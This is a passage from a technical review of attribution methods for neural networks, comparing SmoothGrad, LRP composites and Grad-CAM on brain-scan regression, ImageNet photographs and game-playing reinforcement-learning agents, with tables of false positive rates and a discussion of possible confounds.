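SmoothGrad ranked the target in the top three in at least 99 percent of cases for each of the eight targets reported. Grad-CAM, applied as usual to the last convolutional layer, did so in 0 to 84 percent of cases. LRP's main fault was false positives. The table gives the false positive rates for four LRP composites, all of which use the epsilon rule in the last layer. Each is named by the rule in its convolutions and, where it differs, the rule in its first layer.

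| Target | Z-plus | Z-plus, flat | Alpha-beta ($\alpha = 2$) | Alpha-beta, flat | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum intensity | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Putamen intensity | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Caudate volume | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Hippocampus volume | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Insular gyrus thickness | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
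| Postcentral gyrus thickness | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Orbital gyrus area | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Gyrus rectus area | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

SmoothGrad also located the scattered lesions best, and its brain-age maps overlapped well with the regions linked to ageing. The overall pattern was the same on a second architecture, DenseNet-121.

The choice of method can reverse a medical conclusion. Siegel and colleagues explained brain-age predictions for 142 people with multiple sclerosis and for matched controls. The fluid-filled ventricles mattered more in patients than in controls in the LRP and Grad-CAM maps, but less in the SmoothGrad, gradient times input and DeepLIFT maps. The authors write that these results cannot both be true. In principle they could be, if predicted age levels off as the ventricles grow, because an enlarged ventricle would then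 contribute a lot to the prediction even though the slope there is small. But DeepLIFT was designed to handle such saturation and its result matched SmoothGrad's, so this explanation is less likely.

### How certain the known answer is

The test with hidden regions shows that the rest of the brain is not enough to predict the target, but the network may still use the rest of the brain when the target region is visible. Suppose a region's raw size is $H = G + L$, where $G$ is an effect shared by the whole brain, $L$ is purely local and the two are unrelated. The corrected target is $L$. If the region is hidden, the network can estimate only $G$, which does not help it predict $L$. If the region is visible, the best prediction is $H - G$, and the network needs the rest of the scan to estimate $G$. An accurate map would then give some weight to other regions.

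Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement, but argue that medical explanations should prioritize the target region. Some of LRP's false positives could be context that the networks used, but probably not most of them, because SmoothGrad found no comparable hot spots in the same networks. However, SmoothGrad could miss weak effects spread over many voxels (three-dimensional pixels).

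### Whether the choice of LRP rules explains the failure

The researchers ran LRP in Zennit 0.5.1 with default parameters. None of their composites used the gamma rule or the box rule, so the results don't show how EpsilonGammaBox would perform. A flat first layer lowered the false positive rate in all 16 comparisons in the table. The average fell from 0.56 to 0.42 with the z-plus rule and from 0.54 to 0.36 with the alpha-beta rule, compared with an average of 0.04 for SmoothGrad.

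How the scans are normalised may explain part of this improvement. According to the companion paper on the prediction targets, preprocessing subtracts a mean of 232.55 and divides by 414.41, so the empty background has a value of −0.56. Under the z-plus rule, a background voxel with a negative weight contributes positively and receives relevance, whereas the flat rule does not depend on voxel values.

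The strongest evidence that the rules are at fault is that gradient times input, which is LRP with the 0-rule, performed well on the same networks. Siegel and colleagues conclude that relevance propagation itself suits brain scans but the composites do not. They suggest three causes, which they did not test separately. The rules may favour high-contrast edges such as the borders of the ventricles, they may lose inhibitory effects that matter when a network predicts a quantity, and extreme voxel intensities may inflate relevance. The z-plus rule is also known to tend to lose information from the upper layers, which may be a related cause because it would make the rule highlight the same prominent structures whatever the target.

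A software mismatch is also possible. Zennit's default ResNet canonizer recognises the residual blocks in torchvision, PyTorch's standard image library, but the 3D networks came from a separate implementation. Unless the researchers adapted the canonizer, each skip connection would have copied relevance into both branches instead of dividing it. This could not fully explain the pattern, because the researchers used a dedicated canonizer for DenseNet-121 and found the same pattern there.

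None of the tests in this section scored SmoothLRP. It would probably not have corrected LRP's errors on the brain scans, because the false highlights also appeared in maps averaged over many people. Random speckle would have faded in such an average, so these errors look systematic, and averaging over noisy inputs would not remove them.

### Why photographs and brain scans disagree

Siegel and colleagues also ran the same methods on 7,769 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, using a two-dimensional ResNet-50. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM scoring well and SmoothGrad worse. They attribute this to the images, since researchers refined LRP's composites on photographs of sharp-edged objects, whereas the relevant features in a brain scan are often faint and diffuse.

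This is plausible, but the two experiments differ in more than the images.

| | Brain scans | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Output explained | Mostly a measured quantity | Score of the true class |
| Values counted | Absolute values | Positive values, after adding up the colour channels |
| Blur before scoring | Gaussian, 4 mm wide at half height | None listed |
| Part of the map kept | Top 1 percent | Top 5 percent |
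| Correct region | Region that determines the target | Outline of the object |

The blur may matter most, because at a resolution of 1 mm it reduces independent speckle about as much as averaging 218 voxels, while SmoothGrad averaged only 20 copies. Every method received the same blur, but noisy maps could benefit most from it. Gradient times input did well on the scans without noise averaging, which suggests that the noise was not essential to SmoothGrad's success. Testing the plain gradient with the same blur would have settled this, but it was not among the methods.

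Counting only positive values, as on ImageNet, also suits LRP better than SmoothGrad, because SmoothGrad's negative values can be as informative as its positive ones.

The experiments show that the ranking of methods can reverse between two realistic set-ups, and that changing the LRP rules changes the score in both domains. The statistics of brain images may cause the reversal, but this is still a conjecture. Testing it would require the same blur, treatment of signs and kind of output for both types of image.

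### A comparison on game-playing networks

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used Zennit to run LRP and SmoothGrad on networks that had learned to play video games by trial and error. For LRP, they used the z-plus rule, with the w² rule in the first layer. For SmoothGrad, they used 20 noisy copies of each input and a noise setting of 0.1. They measured how much of each map fell on objects such as the ball and the paddles.

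In a custom version of Pong, LRP gave the objects the largest share of the total. The gradient, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method each gave more than 60 percent to the background. Beylier and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer LRP, but they did not know how much the networks used the background. Small absolute values also add up over a background this large. If the objects cover 3 percent of the screen and their derivatives are 20 times as large as the background's, the background still gets 62 percent of the total. LRP and SmoothGrad also explained slightly different things, because LRP weighted the neurons of the last hidden layer by their relevance to the output, while SmoothGrad explained that layer's activations directly.

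The methods agreed much more on differences between networks. The researchers compared networks trained with four algorithms to play Breakout, a game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. LRP assigned about 60 percent of the relevance to the bricks for networks trained with DQN and QR-DQN, compared with about 20 percent for A2C and PPO. SmoothGrad and the other two methods also showed that the DQN and QR-DQN networks relied more on the bricks.

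Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN networks lost nearly all their score, while the other two kinds played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any network. LRP and SmoothGrad therefore both identified the networks that depended on the bricks, although they placed different shares of the map on the objects. Comparing the same object across networks is a fairer use of either method, because a bias towards large or bright objects affects every network's map in a similar way.
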